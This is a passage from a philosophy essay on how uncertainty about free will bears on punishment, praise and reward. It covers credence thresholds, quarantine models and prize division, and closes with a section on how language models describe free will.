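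A retributivist might answer that we should require stronger proof that we have the right person than that he has free will. If the police arrest the wrong man, the real robber is still at large. If they arrest Jeremy and it turns out that nobody has free will, they have at least stopped a robber. Kolber agrees that this is why most people care more about mistaken identity, but he points out that stopping robbers is a benefit and has nothing to do with desert. For someone who cares only about desert, if Jeremy lacks free will, he deserves punishment no more than the wrongly arrested man does.

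Courts sometimes apply the strict standard to a defendant's control over his actions. In *People v. Newton* (1970), a California appeals court reviewed the case of Huey Newton, whom prosecutors accused of shooting a police officer. Newton said he had been shot in the abdomen and was unconscious at the time. The court held that the jury should have considered this, and prosecutors had to prove his responsibility beyond a reasonable doubt, just as they had to prove he was there. Kolber sees no clear moral reason to treat free will differently.

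The strict instructions to juries may have a practical reason, though. Jurors who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so a court may have to ask for near certainty to get fairly reliable verdicts. That would explain the instructions without implying that everyone who thinks about punishment has to be 95% sure that it is justified. But this explanation wouldn't reduce *k*, and a retributivist who accepts anything like Blackstone's ratio still needs a credence of about 0.91.

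### Knowingly punishing and risking a mistake

In *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, one of several replies to Kolber in the University of Illinois Law Review, Atiq defends a version of retributivism in which desert mainly limits punishment. On this view, preventing crime is one reason to punish people, but it is always wrong to punish someone who doesn't deserve it. Atiq argues that this prohibition applies to *knowingly* punishing the undeserving, not to risking it. A judge who is 50% sure that Jeremy deserves prison doesn't know that he is undeserving. The risk still counts against the sentence, but the judge may weigh it against the harm Jeremy would do to future victims.

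Atiq also thinks Kolber has misunderstood the reasonable doubt standard. Jurors decide whether Jeremy robbed the bank, not whether human beings have free will. The standard therefore shows at most that we should be very sure he deserves punishment *assuming* that people have free will and so on. We have good reasons to require that much even if we doubt those assumptions. For example, a town that wants to deter robbers has to make sure that the people it punishes are robbers.

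If a judge sentences enough people with 50% confidence that each deserves punishment, some of them will almost certainly be undeserving, and the judge knows it. Atiq compares this with giving a large population a vaccine that prevents a debilitating disease but will kill someone. We may think giving the vaccine is permissible because nobody can say in advance who will die. Similarly, nobody can say which prisoners are undeserving, and Jeremy can't say that he is one of them.

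The comparison works better for mistaken identity than for free will. If each of 1,000 inmates has an independent 50% chance of not deserving punishment, about 500 of them don't deserve it. But if the doubt is about whether anybody has free will, then either all 1,000 are undeserving or, as far as free will is concerned, none of them is. The judge no longer knows that he is punishing some undeserving people, which helps Atiq, but he is accepting an even chance that every sentence he has passed was undeserved. Atiq mentions in a note that the cases may not be independent if the uncertainty concerns free will, but he sets this aside.

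Even if Atiq is right, his argument supports only the part of Jeremy's sentence that protects people. The six extra years wouldn't prevent any crimes, so nothing would weigh against the risk that Jeremy doesn't deserve them.

### Putting numbers on moral claims

Sigler, in *Humility, Not Doubt*, objects to the whole calculation. We can test whether Jeremy robbed the bank, so it makes sense to give that a probability. But according to Sigler, giving a probability to a moral claim, such as that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, is a category mistake, because no observation could prove or disprove it. In her view, we can only ask how well the claim fits with our other beliefs and stay open to better arguments. She adds that disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that a moral claim is false.

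Kolber agrees that a poll of philosophers can't settle the matter, although he uses the 2009 PhilPapers survey to suggest that 88% would be a fairly generous level of confidence in free will. But a credence can express how much we would risk on a claim, without being the result of a test, and a judge who sentences Jeremy is risking several years of Jeremy's life. Kolber also notes that his argument would work with phrases such as "somewhat confident" instead of numbers. If we couldn't say even roughly how confident we are, a prisoner could fairly ask why we are willing to lock him up.

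### Milder punishments and the claims of victims

In *Retributivism, Justification and Credence*, Jeppsson (2020) uses the epistemic argument only against harsh retributivist systems. This restriction matters because retributivists don't have to favour long prison sentences. In Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty*, she points out that a single year in prison could express serious condemnation in a society that rarely imprisons anyone. Some retributivists even think that what offenders ultimately deserve is to feel guilty. They might favour something like restorative justice, in which Jeremy would meet the tellers, hear what he did to them and try to make up for it.

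Milder punishment doesn't necessarily lower the threshold, because the threshold depends on a ratio, *k*. Halving Jeremy's sentence would do him about half as much harm if he didn't deserve it, but it might also achieve only half as much if he did, leaving *k* unchanged. A milder response helps only if it gives a deserving offender most of what he deserves while doing much less harm to an undeserving one. Someone who thinks Jeremy deserves above all to feel guilty could say this about a meeting with the tellers, but someone who thinks he deserves ten years in a cell couldn't say it about that sentence. The first person might put *k* at 1.5, so that 63% would be enough.

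Retributivists can also argue that *k* is smaller than Blackstone's ratio suggests, because we wrong a deserving offender's victims if we let him go. The philosopher Jean Hampton, for instance, thought that a wrongdoer treats his victim as worth less than himself, and that we deny the victim is worth less when we punish him in retribution. On such a view, the tellers have a complaint if the town does not punish Jeremy.

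However, their complaint would have to be very serious to change the result. If *k* is 10 without the complaint, sparing a deserving offender would have to become nearly six times as bad before a credence of 63% was enough to justify punishment (10 ÷ 1.7 is about 5.9). And if punishment matters because it shows the tellers that they count, the town could perhaps show them this in other ways, such as by publicly condemning the robbery and compensating them generously.

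Future victims are different because the case for protecting them doesn't depend on Jeremy deserving punishment. If imprisoning him prevents crimes, it does so even if nobody has free will. If *b* is this benefit, measured in the same units as *k*, the condition for punishing him becomes *p* > (*k* − *b*)/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 10, a credence of 63% is enough if *b* is above about 3.1. A pure retributivist can't count *b* as a reason to punish, but anyone willing to combine desert with safety can.

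### Combining reasons to punish

Philosophers have often tried to combine retributivism with consequentialism, which here means justifying punishment by its good effects. The criminologist Norval Morris thought that desert should set a maximum and a minimum sentence, and that judges could choose between them on other grounds. He approved of a London judge who in 1958 gave nine white men four years each, at least twice the usual sentence, for what seem to have been racially motivated attacks. The judge wanted to make an example of them. Kolber objects that such a theory lets the state use these men to frighten others up to a certain limit, beyond which no amount of crime prevention could warrant a longer sentence. He doesn't see what could justify such a sudden change.

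Kolber prefers what he calls epistemic hybrid theories, which start from a person's uncertainty, such as being 70% confident in retributivism and 30% in consequentialism. He offers three tentative examples.

**Value-discounted consequentialism.** A consequentialist normally counts Jeremy's suffering in prison as bad. If she is 80% confident of this and 20% confident that deserved suffering is neither good nor bad, she can give his suffering 80% of its usual weight. Suppose a fifth year in prison would reduce Jeremy's well-being by 10 points and prevent crimes that would do 9 points of harm. An ordinary consequentialist would release him after four years, but one who discounts his suffering would count his loss as 8 points and keep him in prison for the fifth.

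**Means-principle-attentive consequentialism.** Another consequentialist is 90% confident that the state may harm one person purely to benefit others. When the harm is small, he ignores his 10% doubt. But he thinks that if using people this way is wrong, killing someone to deter others is terribly wrong, so even a 10% chance that it is wrong is enough to stop him.

Under consequentialism-backstopped retributivism, a retributivist who is unsure of her theory might punish an offender only as much as both retributivism and consequentialism allow. Suppose she is 80% confident in retributivism, 19% in consequentialism and 1% in the view that we should abolish punishment. Her confidence in retributivism is below the 91% threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But if both retributivists and consequentialists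 would accept a sentence, she can be 99% confident that it has some adequate justification.

Shaw (2021), in *The Epistemic Argument Against Retributivism*, proposes a similar rule, which she calls a convergence requirement. The state should punish someone only if there is enough agreement among the main theories of punishment that it should. If retributivism fails, the sentence may still be justified because it protects people, and vice versa. This rules out framing an innocent man to calm a crowd, which retributivists reject. It also rules out punishing a guilty man who is completely harmless, if only retributivists support punishing him.

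A second justification doesn't remove doubts that the two theories share. If we are only 95% sure that Jeremy was the robber, the retributivist's 99% falls to 94%. Both theories could also be wrong, because perhaps nobody has free will and it is wrong to harm one person to deter others. Someone who takes that possibility seriously needs a justification that relies on neither desert nor deterrence.

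Sigler objects instead that spreading our beliefs across several theories is a kind of moral cowardice. She thinks that if we have to do something that may be terribly wrong, we should feel the weight of it. But a judge can follow Kolber's advice and still regret what she may be doing to Jeremy. If anything, a judge who writes down a 20% chance that he doesn't deserve punishment is less likely to forget that she may be wronging him.

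Kolber thinks consequentialists don't have the same problem as retributivists, because failing to punish may be as harmful as punishing. Whether it is depends on the facts. Imprisoning a harmless man ruins years of his life and hurts his family, while leaving one guilty man unpunished may have no noticeable effect on crime. So consequentialists may also have reason to prefer too little punishment to too much.

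### Quarantine instead of punishment

Caruso's alternative doesn't involve desert or punishment. If a traveller arrives with a dangerous infectious disease, the state may keep her in isolation although she has done nothing wrong. We may also defend ourselves against an attacker who is not responsible for what he is doing. Caruso argues that the state may restrain dangerous offenders for the same reason, and he calls this the public health-quarantine model. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, describes its main requirements:

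- The state may use coercion only against offenders who pose a serious threat, and it must choose the least restrictive measure that will deal with the threat.
- It should try to prevent crime by reducing the social causes of both crime and ill health, including unjust inequality.
- It must protect the dignity and welfare of the people it detains.

Under this model, the town would ask how likely Jeremy is to rob another bank and whether something short of prison, such as supervision or treatment for a gambling problem, would stop him. Caruso would also abolish life sentences without parole and repeal laws that impose very long sentences for a third offence.

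Critics worry that such detention could go on indefinitely. A retributivist who thinks that Jeremy deserves ten years must release him after ten years, however dangerous he is. Under the quarantine model, the state could keep him as long as he remains a serious threat. Shaw, who admires the model, accepts that some offenders would in practice spend the rest of their lives in detention, although parole would always be possible. Regular reviews would help, but they would assess only whether Jeremy is still dangerous, not whether he has been detained long enough.

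Another worry is that people can be dangerous without having committed a crime. The traveller with the disease hasn't harmed anyone, so if danger justifies detention, it is hard to see why the state should wait for a dangerous person to commit a crime. Caruso's requirement that the person be an offender doesn't seem to follow from the theory.

Defenders can reply that we are very bad at predicting who will commit crimes. Suppose that ten of a town's 10,000 adults will commit a serious violent crime in the next few years, and that a test identifies nine of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. If the town detained everyone flagged, it would hold about 509 people, about 500 of whom would not have committed such a crime. This is clearly not the least restrictive way to protect the public. A past robbery is also much better evidence of danger than a questionnaire, which gives the state a reason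 to concentrate on offenders. But this reply depends on the tests being inaccurate. If someone invented a nearly perfect one, defenders would have to allow preventive detention or admit that people have a right to be left alone until they do something wrong.

Saul Smilansky has argued since 2011 that free will skeptics can't consistently accept ordinary prisons. If nobody deserves hardship, he thinks, the state must compensate the people it locks up by making their lives as pleasant as it can, in something like a luxury hotel that they can't leave. Smilansky calls this "funishment". It would be extremely expensive, and it would deter so few people that crime would rise and the state would have to lock up even more people. He takes this to show that skepticism defeats itself in practice.

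Skeptics can deny that they owe offenders so much. We think a state must treat quarantined travellers decently, but it needn't put them in luxury hotels. Still, Smilansky has a point about compensation. When a state takes someone's land to build a road, it normally pays the owner, because one person shouldn't bear the whole burden of something that benefits everybody. If Jeremy doesn't deserve to lose his freedom, then he too is bearing a burden for everybody else, and Caruso's model may have to be more generous than voters would like.

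### The standard of proof for quarantine

Caruso argues that his model doesn't have to meet the high standard he sets for retributivists, because it is not a form of punishment and any harm it does is an unintended side effect. Shaw agrees that it isn't punishment but thinks it must meet the same standard. Detention under the model would still be coercive, would often cause distress and stigma, and could last for decades. It would be strange to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to justify a retributive fine but much less to justify detaining someone for twenty years under Caruso's model.

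Shaw also argues that the harm is intended. Suppose Albert pays Brian to kidnap a rival, Charlie, and keep him in a secure building for ten years. Brian makes the building as comfortable as possible and is sorry about any distress. Even if he doesn't mean Charlie to suffer, he does mean to take away ten years of Charlie's freedom, which is itself a serious harm. A state that detains Jeremy has a much better reason than Brian, but it takes away his freedom just as deliberately.

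Caruso wants to keep the usual standard of proof at the trial, but his reasoning would also lower it. If quarantine needs less justification because it is humane and non-punitive, then it should also take less evidence to establish that Jeremy committed the robbery.

Shaw thinks the quarantine model can meet the higher standard. Nearly everyone, including people who disagree about free will, accepts that we may stop a murderer from killing again. The state would have to establish this right of defence and show that the danger justifies the particular measure. It wouldn't have to prove that Jeremy would otherwise rob another bank. Similarly, if pressing a button had a 10% chance of destroying the world, we could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that it was right to stop people from pressing it, even though the button would probably do nothing.

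But the right of defence justifies less harm than most criminal justice systems inflict. Following Victor Tadros, Shaw distinguishes between harming someone to remove a threat he poses and harming him as a tool for some other purpose. Keeping Jeremy away from banks removes a threat he poses, but keeping him in prison to frighten other would-be robbers uses him against threats from other people, which is much harder to justify. If he stops being dangerous, self-defence no longer gives the town a reason to hold him, even if his release encourages somebody else.

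### Jeremy's sentence

Suppose that Jeremy will be dangerous for about four years, and that retributivists think he deserves a ten-year sentence. Ruth and Omar want the extra six years. The table is based on a credence of 63% that he deserves those six years, and on the assumption that a longer sentence wouldn't deter anyone else.

| Approach | What happens to Jeremy |
|---|---|
| Retributivism that ignores uncertainty | Ten years in prison |
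| Retributivism alone, with *k* at 10 | No punishment, because 63% is below 0.91 and safety doesn't count as a reason |
| Retributivism alone, with *k* below 1.7 | Ten years in prison |
| Atiq's retributivism | Four years, because a longer sentence would prevent no crimes |
| Value-discounted consequentialism | Four years, or a little longer if the benefits of a fifth year nearly equal its costs |
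| Means-principle-attentive consequentialism | Four years |
| Consequentialism-backstopped retributivism | Four years, the most that both theories support |
| Shaw's convergence requirement | Four years at most |
| Caruso's quarantine model | Detention or supervision for as long as he poses a serious threat, probably about four years |
| Quarantine as Smilansky thinks skeptics must run it | The same length of time, in great comfort and at great expense |

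Most of these approaches recommend about four years, for different reasons, so the town could agree on that sentence without deciding whether Jeremy has free will. The AI would also have a good reason not to add the six extra years merely because the residents' claims add up to a positive total. To justify the extra years, someone would have to be far more certain about desert than the arguments support, or think that undeserved punishment is hardly worse than undeserved leniency.

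The agreement depends on how long Jeremy remains dangerous. If he injured his back while running from the bank and could never rob anyone again, he would be released at once under both the quarantine model and Shaw's requirement. Ruth and Omar would think he had got away with the robbery. If he were still dangerous after ten years, the town could keep him under Caruso's model, but Ruth and Omar would have a reason to demand his release, since he would already have served all the time they think he deserves.

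## Deciding on credit, praise and reward

If Jeremy doesn't deserve his prison sentence, the town takes six years of his life unjustly, whereas undeserved praise for the vaccine scientist probably harms nobody. So it would be odd to demand near certainty about free will before thanking her. Some philosophers go further and argue that deserving credit takes less control than deserving blame. If they are right, she might deserve her prize even if Jeremy didn't deserve his punishment.

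### Whether praise requires less control than blame

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argued that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. In a later book, Wolf described a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in without stopping to think. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the beach. It would be strange to admire her less for that. But if a deprived childhood has left a man unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, his inability seems to excuse him.

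Dana Nelkin developed the idea in a 2011 book. According to the review *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin* (2014), she holds that people are responsible for an action if and only if they act with the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. This condition has different results for good and bad actions. The scientist did a good thing for good reasons, which shows that she had the ability. If Jeremy had the ability but didn't use it, he could have acted on the reasons against the robbery, so he could have done otherwise.

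Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, object with a pair of cases modelled on Frankfurt's. Martha sees a child struggling in the water and rescues her. If she had considered not doing so, irresistible guilt would have made her jump in anyway. Joe decides to push a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to do it if he wavered, but Joe pushes the child without wavering. Neither Martha nor Joe could have done otherwise. Martha seems to deserve praise, as Wolf would expect, but Joe seems just as clearly to deserve blame.

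Fischer and Ravizza think Wolf generalised from too few kinds of example. In her cases of blameless wrongdoing, such as kleptomania, whatever makes the act unavoidable also produces it, whereas Max's device makes the drowning unavoidable without producing it. They accept that a weaker asymmetry might hold for acts that are unavoidable because of what actually produced them, though they doubt it would do much to relieve the traditional worries about free will. *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry* (Mayr, 2019) defends a restricted version of the asymmetry.

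The weaker asymmetry is still the one that matters for Jeremy and the scientist. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature actually produce what people do, whereas Max's device is only a backup. If determinism also removes the ability to do otherwise, as the consequence argument is meant to show, then the scientist could deserve credit while Jeremy deserved no blame. Wolf tried to avoid this result by arguing that wrongdoers need only a psychological ability to do otherwise, which determinism doesn't threaten. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the consequence argument is about as worrying as before.

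Libertarians like Ruth will usually reject the asymmetry, because a scientist whose choices were settled before her birth is no more their ultimate source than Jeremy is of his. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends the view that nobody is responsible for anything unless they could have acted otherwise on some occasion. One of its premises is that "You ought to do X" is the right advice only for someone able to do X. The premise works well for blame, because if Jeremy ought to have gone home, he must have been able to. It is less useful for praise, because if the scientist ought to have worked on the vaccine, it follows only that she was able to, which nobody doubts.

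### Praise that harms nobody

Even if praise and blame require the same control, we may need less evidence of that control to praise someone than to blame them. *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* (Vilhauer, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. The mere possibility of rain is a good enough reason to take an umbrella, but it doesn't excuse you from helping to pay for a well when a village that once saved your life is running out of water.

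In Vilhauer's main example, neuroscientists secretly put a device in Pip's brain that may randomly take over his reasoning and make him do something heroic. Pip then risks his life to save a man from a shark. Nobody, including Pip, can tell whether the device caused the rescue. If it did, it completely bypassed his own reasoning, and he deserves no credit. Vilhauer thinks we may still praise Pip if there is only a 10% chance that the rescue was his own doing, and sees no reason to stop at 5% or 1%. But if the same kind of device might have caused a murder, even a 1% chance that it did is enough to rule out severe retribution.

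This agrees with the confidence threshold for punishment, which falls towards zero as an undeserved response does less harm. However, Vilhauer says that if we *knew* the device had caused the rescue, we could only pretend to praise Pip. The argument also makes praise permissible without making it obligatory.

Vilhauer hopes that people who disagree about free will can compromise. He argues that anyone who thinks free will is worth debating as a way to find the truth should admit that both positions are open to reasonable doubt. A believer in free will should then give up severe blame, and a skeptic may go on praising people.

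The weakness of this approach is that the praise can be insincere. If a skeptic tells the scientist that she deserves the town's admiration, while thinking there is a 99% chance that she doesn't, the scientist could reasonably feel deceived when she finds out. Vilhauer may be right that a mistake about how much evidence praise requires would do little harm, but that doesn't make the compliment honest. The skeptic can avoid the problem by calling the work brilliant and thanking the scientist for it.

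### When somebody else goes without

Vilhauer mentions that praise can make people content with mediocre work, and that singling out one member of a group for praise can hurt the others. The town could avoid the second problem by praising people privately or praising everyone who tried. Neither approach works for prize money or a job that only one person can have, because what goes to one scientist can't go to another.

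The loser can then ask for a justification, and it is no longer enough to say that the reward does no harm. How strong the justification must be depends on what she loses. In a dispute over prize money, giving too much to one scientist is about as bad as giving too little to the other. Civil courts, which mostly decide who owes money to whom, usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and a similar standard seems reasonable here. But suppose a hospital gives its last bed to a scientist because of her achievements, and another patient dies. That patient has lost as much as anyone could lose by an undeserved punishment, so the claim that the scientist deserved the bed must be nearly certain, just as a claim that someone deserves punishment must be.

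Suppose two scientists compete for the same cash reward, and the AI is only 59% sure that people have the control that basic desert requires. Its doubt weakens both claims equally, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer either scientist. But it does strengthen the case for spending the money on something that nobody has to deserve in this sense, such as vaccinating children whose parents can't pay.

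### Talent, character and effort

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have held that justice is done when people get the goods and evils they deserve. John Rawls rejected this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that nobody deserves her natural talents, any more than she deserves to be born into a rich family. He also rejected the objection that people deserve credit for the effort they put into developing their talents, because the character that enables someone to make the effort depends largely on fortunate family and social circumstances, for which she can claim no credit.

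Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that what makes people deserving doesn't have to be something they deserve. The scientist may have done nothing to deserve her intelligence, but she used it to make a vaccine, and on this view that can be enough to make her deserving. He also argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly, or received from someone who had a right to give it away, whether or not they deserve it. He complained too that in Rawls's argument everything admirable about a person comes from outside influences, which is an odd way to treat people whose autonomy Rawls wanted to respect.

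On the stronger reading of Rawls's argument, nobody can deserve anything that depends on something undeserved. This is very close to Galen Strawson's regress, and it should also imply that Jeremy doesn't deserve punishment. Rawls didn't draw that conclusion, and thought it misleading to treat punishment and the distribution of income as mirror images. On the more modest reading, an unearned head start can't justify a larger share, which people can accept whatever they think about free will.

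Ruth can agree with Rawls about talent but disagree with him about effort. A happy childhood made it easier for the scientist to work hard, but it may not have determined whether she would. Omar will side with Nozick, because he already denies that people must deserve or choose the character they act from. Nozick's argument about entitlement assumes nothing about free will beyond the ordinary difference between giving something away and having it taken, so even a skeptic could accept it. But it doesn't help much with a prize the town hasn't yet awarded, because neither scientist owns the money.

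Some defenders of merit deny that talent is a matter of luck. Napoletano (2022), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, discusses Thomas Mulligan's argument that a person could not have had different genes, because anyone with different genes would have been somebody else. On his view, fair schools would deal with the luck of having rich parents, and a scientist's inborn talent would not be luck, since she couldn't have lacked it. But Rawls can reply that she did nothing to earn her genes, even if she couldn't have had others. She is also lucky to live at a time when people pay for talents like hers.

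*Brute Luck Equality and Desert* argues that a plausible theory of desert can and must be compatible with neutralising the effects of brute luck, which is luck that people had no part in. On this view, a town could compensate a scientist for a bad start and still reward her for what she did afterwards.

### What people actually reward

Whether people agree with Rawls that income differences due to genetic luck are unfair seems to depend on how one asks. The philosophers Chris Freiman and Shaun Nichols asked some people to suppose that some earn more than others "solely because they have genetic advantages". Other people read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be jazz singers and practise equally hard. Beth has the better voice because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. Giberson (2008) recounts in *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete* that people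 who got the abstract question said the difference in income was unfair, while those who read about the singers said it was fair.

Giberson suggests that the story gives people a good performance to reward, while the abstract question mentions only a genetic accident. One of his readers suggested that earning more "solely" because of one's genes sounds like getting a job because one's brother-in-law runs the company. Both explanations may be right. The questions were also about fairness, and someone could think it fair for Beth to keep her earnings, as Nozick would, without thinking she deserves them.

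People may even prefer talent to effort while saying the opposite. The psychologists Tsay and Banaji (2011), in *Naturals and strivers*, studied how experts judge musicians. The Harvard Gazette (2011) describes an experiment in which more than 100 professionally trained musicians read profiles of two performers, one naturally gifted and the other hard-working, and heard a clip of each. Both clips were the same recording, and most of the musicians didn't notice. On average they preferred the "natural", even when they said that hard work mattered more. (The questions were about talent, success and hiring, so the musicians may have been predicting who would play better in future.)

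*Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2021) tested whether people make allowances for circumstances that discourage effort. Andre hired workers to look up email addresses, and a lottery set each worker's pay at either $0.50 or $0.10 per address. Workers who knew they would get the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, while those who knew they would get the low rate completed 5.0. Americans recruited as "spectators" then saw pairs of workers, one on each rate, and could divide each pair's earnings however they liked.

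Andre told 324 spectators that both workers had learned their pay rates only after finishing, so that neither had more reason to work hard. He told another 329 that the workers had known their rates from the start. If spectators made allowances for the discouraging effect of a low rate, the second group should have given more to the low-paid worker. The second group gave him 43.6% of the money, and the first gave him 44.1%. He would have had 31.9% if nobody had redistributed anything. The results rule out extra compensation for discouragement of more than 0.8 percentage points.

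The spectators estimated the effect of pay fairly accurately. They guessed that workers would do about 3.5 times as much for the high rate, and the true figure was 3.3. Their difficulty seems to have been that they couldn't know what an individual worker would have done at a different rate. In a further experiment with 945 people, Andre told some of them that the low-paid worker would have done as much as the other worker if paid the same rate, and told others that he would have done no more than he did. The first group gave him 9.7 percentage points more than the second.

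But many people still paid for the work actually done. Andre estimates that 40% of people reward actual effort whatever the circumstances, 28% reward the effort people would have made in equal circumstances, 16% accept any inequality and 15% always divide the money equally.

The experiment doesn't show that the 40% are compatibilists, because it tests how people treat influences on a choice, and Ruth and Omar may well agree about those. A low rate of pay makes hard work less attractive but not impossible, so Ruth could hold a discouraged worker fully responsible for stopping early.

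Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018), in *Choice and personal responsibility*, studied choices that gave people almost no control over what they earned. In the main online experiment, pairs of workers did the same job. One then won $8 in a lottery and the other got nothing, and a spectator from the general population of Norway could redistribute the money. Some workers had made no choice. Others had picked the colour of the winning ball, with equal odds for both colours. A third group had chosen between entering the lottery and accepting a guaranteed $0.25.

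| What the workers chose | Spectators who divided the money equally | Spectators who left the loser with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 5% |
| The colour of the ball | 61% | 11% |
| The lottery instead of $0.25 | 58% | 17% |

Spectators allowed 81% more inequality on average when workers chose a colour, and 128% more when workers chose the lottery. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this. About 82% of spectators in the colour condition said that the workers had no control over their earnings, and the effect was about as large among them. Spectators who did better on a test of careful thinking were no less affected.

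No account of free will considered so far would make the loser responsible for the colour of a ball. Perhaps some spectators thought that people who enter a lottery accept its result, which is closer to Nozick's idea of entitlement than to desert. This explanation is less convincing when the only alternative to the lottery was 25 cents. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people give moral weight to the mere fact that someone made a choice. An AI that asked the residents only how they would divide some money could therefore easily misread respect for choice, or for the rules of a game, as a belief about desert.

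### Dividing a prize between two scientists

Suppose Irene, who worked separately, helped make the vaccine possible by solving some of the problems that the vaccine scientist, Nora, couldn't. The town has $1 million to divide between them, and the only rule is that the money should honour the people behind the vaccine.

Nora grew up in a wealthy family, went to excellent schools and runs a large laboratory. Irene grew up poor and has a small laboratory with old equipment. Both kept working for twenty years when they could have had easier careers. Experts agree that the vaccine required 50 steps, all about equally important, and that Nora completed 35 and Irene 15. They estimate that Irene would have completed 25 steps with Nora's laboratory, and 35 with Nora's laboratory and schooling.

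Ruth gives credit for undetermined choices. Neither scientist chose her parents or her first school, but each repeatedly chose to continue when she might have given up. Ruth can't observe whether those choices were undetermined, and she has no reason to think one woman's were harder than the other's, so she divides the money equally. If Irene had turned down far better jobs, Ruth would give her more.

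Omar cares about what each scientist achieved with her own abilities, wherever she got them. He doesn't correct for Nora's education, because it has become part of how she thinks, but he does correct for her equipment, which is not part of her. So he compares Nora's 35 steps with the 25 that Irene would have completed in an equally good laboratory, which gives Nora 35/60 of the prize, or about $583,000.

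Their skeptical neighbour wants the prize to encourage research. If the town rewarded results alone, scientists in poor laboratories might see no point in competing. If it always paid everyone the same, nobody would gain by doing more. She divides half of the money by results and half equally, so Nora gets $350,000 + $250,000 = $600,000.

A Rawlsian would first look at the rules, because Rawls thought people may legitimately expect whatever fair institutions have promised them. Since these rules promise no particular shares, she would start from an equal division and let Nora have more if this benefited the people who are worst off. If the skeptic is right about incentives, and the resulting vaccines reach the poor, the Rawlsian can accept the skeptic's division. Rawls's principles are mainly about the basic institutions of a society, though, so applying them to one prize goes beyond their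 main purpose.

| Resident | Nora | Irene | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (libertarian) | $500,000 | $500,000 | They persevered equally when they could have given up. |
| Omar (compatibilist) | $583,000 | $417,000 | It reflects what they did, or would have done, with equal equipment. |
| Skeptic | $600,000 | $400,000 | It encourages good results without discouraging scientists in poor laboratories. |
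| Rawlsian | $500,000, or $600,000 if the worst off benefit | $500,000, or $400,000 if the worst off benefit | Unearned advantages don't justify a larger share, but benefits to the worst off can. |

None of these divisions follows from a view about free will alone. Another libertarian might say that Nora's 35 steps came from her own free choices and give her $700,000. Another compatibilist might reward effort instead of results and agree with Ruth. The residents also have to decide what the prize is for, like the office workers who disagreed about the basis of a colleague's raise.

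They can still agree on a lot. Everyone would honour both scientists publicly, which costs almost nothing, though the skeptic would call it thanks. Everyone would give Nora at least $500,000 and Irene at least $400,000. Only the last $100,000 is in dispute, and the town could spend it on equipment for poorly funded laboratories. The skeptic and the Rawlsian would have good reasons to like that. Ruth might object that Irene deserves the $100,000, but she may prefer spending it on equipment to giving it to Nora.

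The experts' estimates matter as much as the philosophy. Most of Andre's spectators did not know what a worker would have done in better circumstances, so they ignored the question. The AI can use a probability instead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Irene would have completed 25 steps in a better laboratory and a 40% chance that she would still have completed 15. The average is 21, and Omar's method gives her 21/56 of the prize, or $375,000. If better equipment would certainly have made no difference, he would give her $300,000, and the amount in dispute would double.

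## Checking how a language model judges desert

So far we have given the town's AI exact credences, such as 0.1 in undetermined control. We can't look up such a number in a real language model, so we have to infer what the model assumes about free will from what it writes. A model might also judge Jeremy sensibly but misdescribe what Ruth thinks about him, so a town that wants to rely on one has to check both its own judgments and its descriptions of other people's views.

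### What models write about free will

The easiest test is to give models questions that philosophers have already answered. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models questions from the 2020 PhilPapers survey. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This was surprising because companies market some models, such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, as having quite different outlooks. Freeborn is wary of calling the answers beliefs, since a model often plays a role suggested by its prompt and may change its answers under pressure from a user.

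The prompt can also lead the model to guess. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". DeepSeek-R1 chose compatibilism. But a model could give that answer just because most philosophers do, and we could learn no more about basic desert from it than from a philosopher's answer.

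Longer answers reveal more. In 2026 the company Opper had several models debate whether free will is real and then vote. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the demand for "uncaused causation" was a straw man that no serious philosopher defends. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its vote in response, and the models voted three to one that free will is real, with Grok 4.20 against. In another debate that Opper published, Claude wrote that free will, "properly understood", is the capacity to deliberate among alternatives and act on reasons. It cited the PhilPapers survey to show that compatibilism is the dominant view.

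The claim about serious philosophers is false. It fits the view of Kane, who thinks a free choice has causes that don't determine it. But O'Connor is also a serious philosopher, and on his account nothing causes a person to produce a free intention. Each debate was run only once, so we can't tell how often Claude would write such things, but the debates do show how Omar's view can pass for a neutral starting point. If Ruth asked whether Jeremy acted freely, and the answer began by defining free will as a capacity to act on reasons, she might not notice that the definition had already settled the question against her.

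Developers publish some of what they want from their models. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 partly by having it criticise and revise its own answers using a set of principles that the company made public. Daily Nous (2025) quotes an account of the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have, which includes being charitable, being good at conversation, and knowing how far to respect people's autonomy and their ability to form their own opinions.

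This is a reason for a model to tell Ruth that philosophers disagree about what free will requires, and to say which view it is using. It doesn't help the model decide what to do when it has to recommend a sentence, because Jeremy will serve only one, whereas Ruth can form her own opinion of him whatever the model writes.

### Simulating people who disagree

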